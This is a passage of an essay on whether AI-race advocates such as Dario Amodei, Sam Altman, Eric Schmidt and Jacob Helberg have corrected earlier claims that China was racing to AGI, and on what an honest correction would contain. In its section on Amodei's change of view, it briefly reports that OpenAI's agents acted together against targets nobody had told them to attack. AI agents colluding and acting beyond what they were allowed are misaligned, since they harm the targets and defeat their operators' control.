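Amodei has changed his position more publicly than any other race advocate. In October 2024, he wanted democracies to build up AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he focused on the dangers and set limits on how democracies should use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, but wanted intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies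 from the inside". He still thought that slowing the technology substantially was untenable.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

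His view of China changed much less. That September he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supported working with China on safety while keeping export controls. He also proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

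Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China. These positions are hard to combine, because estimates of that lead in 2026 ranged from Graylin's two or three months to President Trump's year or more. Unless Trump was right, democracies acting alone could not gain even one year, and they would need an agreement with Beijing to gain the rest.

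An agreement depends partly on how Amodei and others talk about China. Falcucci argued in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Beijing was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". He suggested talking instead about what both sides stand to lose. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Chinese state media might have said this no matter how politely Amodei had written, because he wanted to keep the chip controls.

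Trump was no more receptive to a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei was now hearing a blunt version of an argument he had helped make respectable. Trump had other sources for it, but his response shows how hard it is for an advocate to take back a simple message once more powerful people are using it.

### Was the earlier view wrong?

Amodei says two developments in the summer of 2026 changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had acted together against targets nobody had told them to attack. Neither had happened when he proposed the entente strategy, so neither shows that his advice was wrong at the time.

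He defends his earlier opposition to a pause in the same way. In 2023, he writes, models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to verify a slowdown, and companies could have admitted outside evaluators, without waiting for more powerful models. The people who signed the July letter were still asking for such tools three years later.

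He also now warns that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of that danger eight years before his entente essay. So the events of 2026 don't explain why he gave it too little weight in 2024, though they do explain why he became more worried.

In November, Dario Amodei admitted that Anthropic had "made many mistakes" in trying to lead the industry without speeding it up, but added that its record "validates the overall strategy". He also acknowledged that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and leading others to race. Amodei's acknowledgement is unusually direct for a chief executive, but it concerns competition between companies and doesn't identify which of his claims about China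 readers should discard.

Self-interest could also explain a change of mind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. That is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but outside evaluators would be useful whatever his motive for inviting them.

### What the others have done

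After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. This may help repair the effects of racing, but it doesn't show the officials he met in 2017 whether he had any basis for describing a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

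Eric Schmidt came closer to correcting the record on China. Schmidt (2022) had described a contest between democracies and authoritarian states over technology platforms. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that China was much less concerned with building superhuman AI than with using the AI it already had. They warned that the United States could fall behind by fixating on AGI. Schmidt still saw a contest with China, but he told a large American audience that it was not mainly about reaching AGI.

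Six weeks after his advertisement about the "AI war", Alexandr Wang joined Schmidt in opposing a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Neither man presented their paper as a correction of the advertisement. In June 2025 Wang went to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence. The job gave him more power over the pace of development and so, on Young's account, a larger share of the duty.

Jacob Helberg does not seem to have withdrawn his statement that China was racing towards AGI. He joined the State Department in 2025 as an under secretary and promoted Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies for chips and AI. He could now ask American intelligence agencies whether his statement was true and tell the public the answer in general terms.

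Aschenbrenner still expects superintelligence soon, as he told his investors in 2026, but his forecast about China needs an update. Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?* quotes his advice to "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to notice as AI revenue exploded and AI began to automate software engineering. By June 2026, AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but the public record still showed no Chinese crash programme. Aschenbrenner may think that one is late or hidden, but he should tell his readers which and explain why.

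### What a sufficient correction would contain

An advocate who still believes a claim owes an answer to the evidence against it and should reconsider that evidence from time to time, but he need not retract the claim. If he no longer believes it, or finds that he never had good grounds for it, he owes a specific correction rather than a general call for caution. Helberg, for instance, could write something like, "In November 2024 I told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Our report contained no evidence of that, and I should have said only that it was possible."

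In those two sentences he identifies the claim, admits that it was unsupported when he made it, and replaces it with one he could defend. A good correction would also describe what China seems to be doing instead. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so if they had another explanation, such as arson. A senator who hears only that China may not be racing to AGI could likewise go on believing that it is. Adding that Beijing has concentrated on spreading AI through its economy would probably help.

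The correction should reach the people who heard the original claim. Szilard wrote to the president in 1939 and tried to reach the president again in 1945. The USCC made its request to Congress, so it should write to Congress, and Helberg should go back to Reuters. Anyone who asked for a policy based on a mistaken claim should say whether they still want the policy. Some supporters of an AGI programme would still want one, because their reasons never depended on what China was doing.

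Critics can make corrections more or less likely. If an advocate who admits a mistake gets more abuse than one who keeps quiet, most will keep quiet. Young feared that blame would have this effect. Critics can still hold Helberg responsible for what he said in 2024, but they should give him credit if he corrects it.
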